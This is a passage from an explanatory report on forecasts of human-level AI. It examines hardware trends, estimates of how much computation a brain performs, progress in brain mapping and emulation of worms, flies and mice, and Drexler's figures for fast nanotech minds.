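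Part of the shortfall comes from a change in chip-making that was under way as Kurzweil's book went to press. For about thirty years, engineers had relied on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. Suppose an engineer shrinks every dimension of a transistor, and the voltage that drives it, by a factor of k. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly

power = C × V² × f

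where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores for each volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. C and V each fall by a factor of k, and the smaller transistor can switch k times as often. Its power use therefore falls by k². But k² times as many transistors now fit in the same area, so each square centimetre of chip gives off exactly as much heat as before. Each generation of chips could have more transistors and run them faster, without getting hotter.

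The rule broke down around 2005 because engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. A transistor that works at a very low voltage doesn't turn off completely, so current leaks through it all the time. With V fixed, a chip that follows the rest of Dennard's recipe gives off k² times as much heat per square centimetre. Manufacturers therefore used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip instead of raising clock speeds, which have stayed at a few billion cycles per second since.

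Moore's law in its narrow sense still held after this change, but the wider claim about speed now depended on the type of job. H kept growing for jobs that programmers can divide among many processors, but grew much more slowly for jobs that have to run one step after another.

This matters less for brains than for many other programs. Neurons all act at the same time, and Sandberg and Bostrom consider models of them naturally suited to parallel computers. They describe a simulation of 22 million neurons and 11 billion connections that sped up in proportion to the number of processors, up to 4,096. With 8,192, the speedup began to fall short of that, with an overhead of 23%.

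### Can the trend outlive its technology?

Kurzweil argues that when one computing technique reaches its limits, another will replace it. In *Where will technology lead us?*, Kurzweil (2002) describes plotting 49 famous computing devices from the previous century. Growth continued through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He therefore counts Moore's law as the fifth paradigm, and he expected molecular computing to be the sixth.

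The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that natural growth that looks exponential turns out to follow an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off at a ceiling. He thinks Kurzweil's curves can rise only about another tenfold from the "knee" where they seem to take off.

Looking at a chart can't settle this, because an S-curve is very close to an exponential until it nears its ceiling. For the logistic, the standard S-curve, the percentage gap below a pure exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling already reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve is 10% below the exponential, and even halfway up it is only one doubling behind. Kurzweil's charts cover many orders of magnitude, and the machines on them scatter widely around the line, so a 10% gap would be invisible. It is also hard for Modis to find the ceiling from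 early data, because a curve still far below its ceiling contains almost no information about where that ceiling is.

Kurzweil agrees that a single technology follows an S-curve, but he claims that a new technology starts to climb as the old one levels off. Modis can reply that a chain of S-curves may itself trace a larger S-curve. Since *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* concedes that matter and energy are apparently finite, they disagree about how high the limit is. Finding it requires studying the physics and engineering of each technology that might come next. Fitting a better curve to data from old computers would not settle the question.

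So far the evidence doesn't fit either prediction well. A ceiling only ten times above the 2012 level would be hard to reconcile with 50% yearly growth in speed per dollar, which produces a tenfold gain in under six years. But computers still use flat silicon chips, and the acceleration Kurzweil expected hasn't happened.

He had reasons to expect it. When Sandberg and Bostrom fitted speed per dollar over separate twenty-year periods, they found groups of doubling times at about 1.3, 2.6 and 1.05 years. Growth was slowest in the 1970s and 1980s, perhaps because cheap home computers used less powerful processors, and then sped up again. Someone looking at the most recent data in 2005 could fairly say that speed per dollar was doubling about every year, but it was a mistake to treat one fast period as a stage in a permanent acceleration.

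### How much computing does a brain do?

Most forecasters measure H against a human brain. A brain doesn't perform floating-point operations, so researchers use several methods to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do the same work.

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye, because its function is well understood. About a million fibres leave it, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the whole retina processes about ten such images per second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So Moravec calculates:

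1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which brings the total to 10¹⁴. In earlier work, Moravec scaled the same 10⁹ by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³. Both methods assume that the rest of the brain is about as hard to imitate as the retina, per unit of volume or per neuron. Carlsmith gives this kind of estimate less weight because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and because it is unclear how much computation it would take to replicate all of the retina's functions. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells point to higher numbers.

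Kurzweil makes his functional estimate in the same way, using other regions of the brain. His book reports that a model of how people locate sounds needed about 10¹¹ calculations per second for roughly a thousandth of the brain, which implies 10¹⁴ for all of it. A model of part of the cerebellum needed about 10⁴ per neuron, which implies 10¹⁵ for 10¹¹ neurons. He rounds these results up to 10¹⁶.

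His more detailed estimate, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, counts every connection:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 10² transactions per second × 10³ calculations per transaction = 10¹⁹

The first three numbers multiply to 10¹⁶, the number of signals that cross connections in the brain each second. If a computer can handle each signal in one calculation, the detailed estimate matches the functional one. The detailed estimate reaches 10¹⁹ only because it assumes that handling a signal properly takes a thousand calculations. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, Kurzweil's 1999 estimate used one calculation per signal and 200 signals per second per connection, which gave 2 × 10¹⁶.

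How much work each signal requires depends on how much biology a model has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom don't choose a level. They list the options and calculate the cost of each:

| What the model includes | FLOP/s | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 to 2023 |
| Each neuron's spikes (electrical pulses) | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrical activity along each neuron's branches | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
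| Chemical concentrations in each part of a neuron | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 to 2201 |

The earlier year in each range applies if prices fall as fast as those of supercomputers, and the later year applies if they fall at the pace of ordinary computers. The second row seems to contain an error, because the roadmap's own inputs (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each, 1,000 steps per second) multiply to 10¹⁹, the same as Kurzweil's detailed estimate. In 2020, a million dollars' worth of V100s provided about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. If speed per dollar has grown by 49% a year since then and keeps doing so, a million dollars will buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in about 2032, thirteen years after the earlier date and ten years before the later one.

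Sandberg and Bostrom thought the third row might be enough, in which case human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. Simpler neuron models might reduce the computing needed. They report that the classic Hodgkin–Huxley equations for a neuron take 1,200 operations per millisecond, while a simplified model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and reproduces about as many kinds of firing pattern. Such simplifications are safe only if the details they leave out don't affect how the whole network behaves.

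Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who wrote his report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods. He found it plausible that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough to match what a brain can do. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%.

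The upper figure comes partly from physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If imitating the brain takes no more than one operation for each bit the brain erases, a computer would need at most about 7 × 10²¹ operations per second. Carlsmith doesn't regard the argument as conclusive, since nothing guarantees that one operation per erased bit is enough.

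His numbers are amounts of computation that would probably be enough, and the true minimum could be far lower. A calculator, for example, does long division without imitating the neurons a person would use. Carlsmith points out that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than to show that nothing less would do.

Later work hasn't narrowed the range. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) models the brain as a brain-like computer and gets results from 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 6.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, in 64-bit arithmetic. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts the computing requirement for a mouse at 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron. Multiplying that by the 86 billion neurons in a human brain gives about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, though human neurons may need more. Papers that only need a unit tend to use a round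 number. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and calls it "a deliberately rough yardstick".

### What the target does to the date

Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Kurzweil's 10¹⁹ are both serious estimates of the brain's computing power, but they differ by five orders of magnitude. Closing that gap takes 16.6 doublings, which is about 17 years if computing power doubles every year, 33 years if it doubles every two, and 28 years at the rate Epoch AI reports for AI chips.

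The next table starts from the 2026 figure in the comparison above, 2.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for $1,000, and assumes that it doubles every 1.7 years.

| Target | FLOP/s | $1,000 buys it in |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina estimate | 10¹⁴ | already |
| Carlsmith's "more likely than not" | 10¹⁵ | 2030 |
| Kurzweil's functional estimate | 10¹⁶ | 2035 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2047 |
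| Kurzweil's count of every connection | 10¹⁹ | 2052 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's electrical activity | 10²² | 2069 |

As Kurzweil says, exponential growth limits how far a bad estimate of the brain's computing power can shift the forecast date. But a hundred-million-fold difference between two estimates still shifts it by about four and a half decades, which is longer than most of these forecasts look ahead. A forecaster who wants a particular year can therefore usually find a respectable estimate that produces it.

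### What a count of operations leaves out

A processor can only work on data it can access, so a fast machine with too little memory spends its time waiting. In 2005 Izhikevich simulated a network on the scale of the human brain, with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections, on a cluster of 27 processors. He couldn't store the strengths of all the connections, which according to Carlsmith would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so the program recalculated them at every step. Simulating one second of brain activity took fifty days. Sandberg and Bostrom call the method ill suited to emulation because regenerated connections can't store what a particular person has learned.

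The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. A single top-end chip can deliver that speed but has at most 288 gigabytes of memory, so the simulation needs four to seven chips just to hold its data. At the same 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, a human brain would fill roughly 4,500 to 9,000 chips. Those chips would also have to exchange signals quickly enough to keep up with one another. The report doesn't estimate how fast the links must be, partly because the answer depends on accurate wiring diagrams that nobody has yet.

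Raw speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a recent year, while the 8-bit computing power of the world's chips grew only 2.6-fold.

Energy affects speed per dollar only through the electricity bill, but it also limits how large a machine can get. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, and the biggest sites are approaching a gigawatt. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which matches Carlsmith's estimate for a brain, so Colossus 2 equals about 1.5 million brains. A gigawatt would power 50 million brains. On those figures, a brain does about thirty times as much computation per watt as the data centre, or three hundred times as much using Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ operations per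 second.

Training is probably the most important omission from these comparisons for present-day AI. Moravec and Kurzweil compared the brain with a computer that runs a finished program, but producing the program may take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition system that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. The largest training run in an Epoch AI overview was for xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain would need about 16,000 years to perform that many.

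A $1,000 machine as fast as a brain may therefore arrive long before anyone could afford to train a mind on it, although it could immediately run a mind that somebody else had trained. Carlsmith thinks estimating the resources needed for training helps put at least a rough number on the difficulty of creating software, because training turns computation and data into programs that nobody knows how to write by hand.

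## The software factor: what reverse engineering the brain would add

Even a fast computer can't think without the right program. In the older formulas, that program was expected to come from reverse engineering the brain. How much this would increase the product depends on what S measures, and writers don't all use S to measure the same thing.

### What S measures

In its simplest form, S equals 1 if somebody has the software and 0 if nobody does. If S is 0, the whole product is 0, however large H and N are. Merkle and Vinge treat software this way, as does Kurzweil in his calculation for 2045.

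S can also be a saving in computation. Bostrom estimates that simulating every neuron separately would take about 10¹⁷ operations per second, based on 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. Moravec's estimate from the retina is 10¹⁴. Programmers would save the difference if they could replace each block of a thousand neurons with an efficient routine that does the same job. Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024, so the thousandfold saving would make sufficient hardware available eleven to sixteen years earlier.

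Bostrom points out that programmers must know what the block of neurons does before they can write the efficient routine, and that they may learn this only by first building a working model of the whole brain. In that case, the second artificial mind would need a thousandth of the computing power, but the first would arrive no sooner. Multiplying H by a thousand to date the first human-level machine would then count a saving that isn't available yet.

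Finally, S might mean better thinking. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom describes a brain copied into a fast computer as only weakly superintelligent, because it would be the same mind running faster. Speed is easy to measure, but that gain comes from H. A strongly superintelligent mind would also think better, and there is no agreed unit for that. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of Bostrom's later book on the subject, calls it embarrassing that we don't know what we mean by "intelligence". The software factor of 100 in this report's opening example is therefore clear only if it means getting the same result with a hundredth of the computation.

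| What S measures | Value | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the software exists | 0 or 1 | Merkle, Vinge, Kurzweil, Bostrom |
| Computation saved | up to 1,000 | Kurzweil (10¹⁹ to 10¹⁶), Bostrom (10¹⁷ to 10¹⁴) |
| Better thinking | no agreed unit | Kurzweil ("trillions-fold"), Bostrom (strong superintelligence) |
| A by-product of faster computers | rises with H | Moravec |

### Why the software might arrive on time

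Bostrom argued carefully in a 1998 paper that the software would be ready when the hardware was. He saw little promise in projects like CYC, whose staff had spent over a decade typing in facts and rules of thumb. He wanted a network that learns as a child does. It would need the right learning rules, a suitable initial structure and rich experience, which cameras, microphones and robot limbs could provide. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and that scientists were not far from knowing them.

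The initial structure worried Bostrom more. If evolution had produced a separate, intricate circuit for every mental ability, researchers would have to work out each one. He cited several experiments that suggest it did not. When scientists rerouted visual nerve fibres in newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound, it became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind since early childhood can use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks very similar across regions and species. If it is a general learning device, programmers need to copy only a few principles, and the system can learn the rest from experience.

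Bostrom guessed that scientists would know those principles in about fifteen years, by 2012. He called this "a wild guess" and supported it mainly with the progress of computational neuroscience over the previous fifteen years. The ferrets and the Braille readers are evidence that there is less to discover than people might fear, but they don't indicate how long the discovery will take. In 2008 Bostrom added that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

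Kurzweil claims that scanning resolution and the amount of brain data double every year, and that working models follow close behind. He also expects the models to be manageable. In replies to critics reproduced in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, he says that researchers already have effective models of several dozen brain regions, and that what a region does is often simpler than the neurons inside it. Similarly, what a pocket calculator's adding circuit does is much easier to understand than the physics of its transistors.

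### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued the opposite in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (MIT Technology Review, 2011). They wrote that each advance in understanding the brain reveals further complexity to explain, a problem they called the complexity brake. Understanding the brain's structure, they said, is "getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

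AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* describes three ways to get the software, all of which Allen and Greaves considered unlikely by 2045: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They argued that scientific understanding advances irregularly, through unpredictable discoveries such as the finding that connections between neurons grow stronger with use. Duplication fails, they argued, because a scan shows the brain's parts but not how they behave. In an example discussed in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they note that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because we also need to know how the parts work together. They also thought AI research was far from building a mind from scratch and was not improving exponentially.

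A week later, Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine with *Kurzweil responds*. He complains that Allen doesn't appear to have read his book, then makes two arguments that deserve more attention.

One argument is about the genome, which contains the inherited instructions for building a brain. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes an earlier version, in which Kurzweil puts the genome at about 50 million bytes after compression, down from 800 million. He estimates that roughly half of that concerns the brain, which makes the brain's design smaller than many commercial programs. The arithmetic supports part of this. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a list of where each of 10¹⁴ connections leads would be about ten million times longer than the compressed genome. Most of the wiring must therefore come from repeated patterns, chance and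 learning.

The genome's small size is good evidence against the idea that every circuit has its own inherited design. But the result of even short instructions can be extremely hard to work out, and living cells supply much of the machinery that carries out the genome's instructions. Skepticblog notes that Kurzweil and his critic, the biologist PZ Myers, agree that nobody could reverse engineer the brain by reading the genome. The genome's size puts no limit on how long scientists will need to find the answer, even though it limits the answer's length. It also favours Bostrom's plan for a machine that learns over any plan to copy an adult mind, since the genome doesn't contain what an adult has learned.

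Kurzweil also points out that halfway through the Human Genome Project, scientists had read only 1% of the genome, and sceptics thought they would never finish. But 1% is only seven doublings away from 100%, and the project finished on time. This is a good reason not to judge an exponential process by its early results. However, scientists could measure their progress on the genome because they knew how many letters there were to read, whereas nobody can say what would count as 1% of understanding the brain.

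In a 2008 issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted to the singularity, the science writer John Horgan reported that researchers had not yet deciphered the neural code, the basic rules by which electrical pulses represent perceptions, memories and decisions. Without those rules, researchers could record every pulse in a brain and still not know what the pulses represented.

Loeb thinks each discovery about the brain raises the threshold, so he sees exponential growth in brain science as a reason to expect a longer wait. If the singularity were close, he writes, this growth would have to be "about to come to a crashing halt". Whether he is right depends on which biological details a thinking machine needs. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists a similar question, which details a faithful emulation needs, among the central unsolved problems.

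AI Impacts concludes that the dispute can't be settled without better measures of progress in brain science and AI. Some measures now exist, at least for data.

### How fast the data have grown

Kurzweil's claim of yearly doubling is specific enough to check. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* tracks how many neurons scientists can record at once, multiplied by how often they can read each one. This product is close to what Kurzweil meant by spatial and temporal resolution, and it has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. The report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), gives a slower long-term rate of about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. The doubling times below are calculated from these figures and from the sizes and costs of connectomes, complete wiring diagrams of nervous systems.

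| Measure | Change | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's claim for scanning and databases | 2× a year | 1.0 |
| Recording capacity since 2008 | 100× in 17 years | 2.6 |
| Recording capacity since the 1980s | 5× per decade | 4.3 |
| Neurons in the largest complete connectome, 1986 to 2024 | 300 to about 140,000 | 4.3 |
| Neurons traced per dollar, 1986 to 2025 | $16,500 to about $100 each | 5.3 |

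Brain data has grown roughly exponentially, which is evidence that the field is accelerating, but the growth has been two and a half to five times slower than Kurzweil said. He needed about twenty doublings between 2005 and 2025, a factor of a million. At the two rates for recording, data grew by a factor of roughly 25 to 200 in that period, and twenty doublings would take 52 to 86 years. If models follow data, as he argues, the software is decades behind his schedule.

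Allen and Greaves could add that even a millionfold increase in data might not have been enough. The worm *C. elegans* gives their view some support, since scientists have had its wiring diagram for forty years.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replies to Allen that nobody has to understand the brain, because scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. Whole brain emulation depends on this idea. A programmer can run an old video game on a new computer by writing software that imitates the old console's chip, one instruction at a time, without knowing anything about the game. Similarly, if researchers copied a brain's wiring and knew how each part responds to its inputs, the copy should behave like the original even if nobody could explain how it thinks.

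Scientists first record a living animal's neurons with electrodes, or with microscopes that detect fluorescent proteins inside active cells. They then preserve the dead brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes to produce a connectome. Programmers turn the connectome into a model, adjust its unknown values until it reproduces the recordings, and ideally connect it to a simulated body to see whether it behaves like the animal.

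The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the real memory or report that there was none.

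Turning the scan into a model is the hard part. An electron microscope shows where neurons meet, but little about how strongly one affects another or which chemicals carry the signal. Emulation therefore requires a good theory of neurons, though not a theory of thought. Allen and Greaves were right that a scan alone doesn't provide that theory of neurons.

#### The worm

*C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. Ordinary computers have long had enough speed and memory to simulate all of them, so H in the formula is no longer a constraint for the worm, and any remaining difficulty must come from software and data.

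White and colleagues published the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans in 1986, after fifteen years of work, much of it tracing neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. They combined images from several worms and found about 5,000 chemical connections between neurons. Later diagrams of individual worms showed that even genetically identical animals can differ in 40% to 50% of their connections.

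Nobody has yet emulated the worm. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* explains why the wiring diagram wasn't enough. Worms bend as they crawl, which makes their neurons hard to follow. A large recent set of recordings covers about 150 neurons in the head, with fewer than two readings per second for sixteen minutes per animal. The diagram also omits much of the communication between neurons. Randi and colleagues used light to activate individual neurons and measured the response of others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't travel as the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't connected to.

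One of the most complete models is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It represents 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel (the pores that let electric charge through a cell's membrane), and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. However, the modellers checked only five neurons directly against electrical recordings. They searched for connection values that matched the worm's observed brain activity, and many sets of values might do that equally well. The model can't yet reproduce the worm's other behaviours.

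Simeon and colleagues took a purely statistical approach, training artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the worms' neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. Each doubling of the training data cut the error by a factor of 1.57, so accurate predictions over about two minutes would need some thirty times as much data, or recordings from around 8,400 worms. The networks don't explain the brain activity they predict, and they don't take into account what the worm is sensing or doing.

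#### The fly, the mouse and the human

The first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, produced by many laboratories and published in 2024, covers about 140,000 neurons. A connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in 2025. Modellers have also had their best results so far with the fly. Philip Shiu, one of the report's authors, and his colleagues built a model of the whole fly brain in which each neuron simply adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sweet tastes and help start feeding. It also made correct predictions about grooming.

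This is evidence that wiring explains a lot, because the modellers didn't tune each neuron separately. But feeding and grooming involve fairly direct paths from the senses to the muscles. Real flies also remember losing a fight or being rejected by a mate, and such a model can't show how, because it doesn't change with experience.

The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, published in 2025. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections, but makes up only about 0.2% of the brain. Researchers had recorded activity in the same tissue while the mouse watched videos, so this is one of the rare cases where structure and activity come from the same animal. People have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons in this sample. The largest comparable human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked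 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

Cost explains part of the gap. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that photographing a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Human proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 for each of 70 million neurons. But the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* finds that the latest AI tracing software makes so few mistakes that checking its work costs about as much as taking the pictures. If that holds for a whole brain, a mouse connectome could cost well under $1 billion.

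According to the report's summary, the cost per neuron is expected to fall to about $1 by 2030, which would bring a human connectome below $100 billion. To fall from $100 to $1 in five years, the cost would have to halve about every nine months, whereas it has halved about every five years since 1986. Better software might produce one sudden drop of that size, but extending the faster rate beyond that would be a mistake.

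Recording brain activity will be harder to scale up than mapping the brain's wiring. Scientists can take years to image a dead brain, but they must record a living one in real time without damaging it. The best coverage achieved in any animal is about 80% of neurons at once, in young zebrafish. In mice it is around 1%. According to the report, whole-brain recording in mammals will probably remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. The report recommends learning how structure determines activity in small animals, then using that knowledge to infer the activity that nobody can record in larger ones. Emulating a human brain was supposed to be possible without understanding how it works, but this approach would require some understanding, in the form of a general scientific law that nobody has found yet.

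### Kurzweil's timetable

Kurzweil expected effective models of the whole human brain by the mid-2020s and the software for human-level intelligence by about 2029. Judged by brain research, he was badly wrong about the first, since the most advanced models of a complete brain in 2025 were of worms and flies. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* projects that models of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. It puts human emulation about a decade or more away, and only with funding on the scale of the Human Genome Project.

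Neuroscientists also haven't produced an account of what each brain region does. A defender could say that Kurzweil wanted only this, not a complete wiring diagram, because he thought a simpler program could then do the same. Some of the best-funded attempts pursued more detail instead. Blue Brain, which began in 2005, aimed to simulate 10,000 realistic neurons within two or three years and later a whole brain. According to Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, its aims later became part of the European Union's Human Brain Project, which had about €1 billion over a decade. Blue Brain yielded useful tools and data, he writes, but several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

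Brain simulations have come much closer to the human brain in scale than in accuracy. Researchers have already run networks of simple neurons that approach the size of a human brain, but without a real brain's wiring and settings, these programs test the computer more than any idea about thinking.

In Kurzweil's defence, few people have worked on the problem. The report estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards brain emulation, and that emulating a brain of under a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Going by Epoch AI's figure for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's computing bill reaches that amount every two or three days. How fast a technology improves depends partly on the people and money devoted to it, and most of the money went elsewhere.

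### AI without reverse engineering

That money went to training large networks on data. Bostrom had considered the main technique, backpropagation, in 1998 and doubted it. In backpropagation, a program compares a network's output with the correct answer, then works backwards through the network to adjust each connection. He wrote that this worked for up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time grew steeply. He also didn't see where detailed correct answers would come from outside a few specialised tasks.

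Developers overcame both problems without any discovery about the brain. Chips that do many calculations at once made it practical to train much larger networks. Developers trained networks to predict the next word in ordinary text, which already contains the correct answers. This method produced the large language models now central to AI.

Bostrom was right to recommend a fairly uniform network, a simple learning rule and a great deal of experience, but wrong to expect the rule to come from neuroscience. Allen and Greaves were right to doubt that scientists would soon understand or copy a brain, but they also thought that AI built from scratch was unlikely to improve quickly, and it did. Moravec's forecast was the most accurate. He expected AI to improve as researchers got faster computers, which describes the last fifteen years better than any forecast based on brain scans.

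AI researchers did borrow from biology. The artificial neuron is a crude copy of the real one, early image-recognition networks took their layered design from studies of the visual cortex, and learning from rewards has roots in animal experiments. But these are general ideas, most decades old, and none required a connectome. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls modern AI systems "fundamentally different from brains". In the Allen Institute article *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Schons says that language models are in a sense brain simulators, because they reproduce behaviour, though without the structure that gave rise to it.

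One conclusion is that the old software factor was unnecessary. If S is a condition, training can meet it without brain science. If it is a saving in computation, better training methods can provide it, and forecasters now measure that saving as algorithmic efficiency. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* defends this view with an imaginary debate about flight, in which a sceptic lists what birds have and flying machines lack, such as flapping wings, and doubts that the machines can work. The essay also lists the obvious objections about AI, for example that artificial networks have no counterpart to a damaged brain's ability to give old tissue a new job. The success of aeroplanes shows that such lists prove little, but not that every item on the AI list is unimportant.

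Brain science may still have a lot to contribute. A teenager has heard perhaps a hundred million words, while developers train language models on more than ten trillion, about a hundred thousand times as many. The comparison isn't quite fair, because children also learn from sight and touch and inherit a brain shaped by evolution, and language models know far more facts than any child. Still, the brain probably has some way of learning from little experience that engineers haven't matched. This would matter most where data are scarce or expensive, as in laboratory experiments. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom suggested that programmers might adapt a few of the brain's basic principles without reproducing every biological detail. Such a discovery would reduce the data needed for training, and it could multiply the gains from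 training instead of replacing them.

The order of events has also differed from Kurzweil's forecast. He expected brain research to produce AI, but researchers now use AI to trace neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, examines whether emulations could arrive early enough to make the development of superintelligence safer.

Some goals still require an understanding of the brain, although building AI may no longer require reverse engineering it. Training a network on text cannot copy a particular person, as the diary example shows. Kurzweil's version of the singularity also still depends on reverse engineering the brain, because it includes the merger with AI that he described in 2024. Engineers who want to add virtual neurons to a living cortex must know how to exchange signals with the real ones.

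## The nanotechnology factor: faster computers, finer instruments and new factories

The hardware for exchanging those signals would have to come from nanotechnology, which has three uses in these arguments. Engineers would use it to build denser and faster computers, to examine a living brain from inside, and to make physical goods fast enough to turn a new design into a working machine the same day. A computer's gain is measured in operations per second, a scanner's in the share of the brain observed, and a factory's in kilograms per day, so no single number covers all three. Anyone who writes N = 1,000 has to say which of these has grown a thousandfold.

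### Drexler's million

The best-known number in the field is a million, and it comes from chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler asks how fast a machine would think if engineers copied the structure of a brain in electronic parts, and he compares two speeds:

| | Brain | Electronics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond to a signal | 10⁻³ seconds | 10⁻¹¹ seconds | 100,000,000 |
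| Speed of a signal | under 100 metres per second | 10⁸ metres per second | 1,000,000 |

He uses the smaller ratio because even a fast switch can't respond until its signal arrives. If a signal travels 10 centimetres in a brain, the journey takes a thousandth of a second, and the synapse (the junction between two neurons) takes about as long again to respond. In the electronic copy, the same journey takes a billionth of a second, and the switch adds a hundredth of that. The whole step is about two million times faster, and the signal's travel takes up nearly all of it.

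A smaller machine would be faster still. Drexler thinks the copy would fit into less than a cubic centimetre, compared with about 1,400 for a human brain. Every path would then be about eleven times shorter, raising the speed-up to more than ten million times.

Because of heat, he settles for a speedup of a million times. He imagines a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of circuits and cooling channels, with a high-pressure water pipe bolted to each end. It would use 15 megawatts, heat three tons of water a minute to boiling point, and do as much design work in ten seconds as a human engineer does in a year.

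These figures are consistent with each other. Fifteen megawatts will warm that much water by 70 to 80 °C. Ten seconds at a million times human speed is ten million seconds of thought, or about 2,800 hours, which is a year of eight-hour days.

The machine thinks a million times faster than a human brain on 15 megawatts. That is 15 watts for each brain's worth of thinking, slightly less than a real brain uses. A million copies running at human speed would do as much work in a day. The speed-up matters most for work in which each step depends on the one before, since extra copies can't make that work go faster.

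Drexler took both of his ratios from 1980s electronics, so neither depends on nanotechnology. He uses nanotechnology to pack the parts into a small block, cool them, and surround each switch with tiny machines that rewire it as the device learns. Some current writers claim a large speed-up without nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on AI risk, gives a figure of at least 10,000 times human speed on existing computers.

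### How much computing a watt can buy

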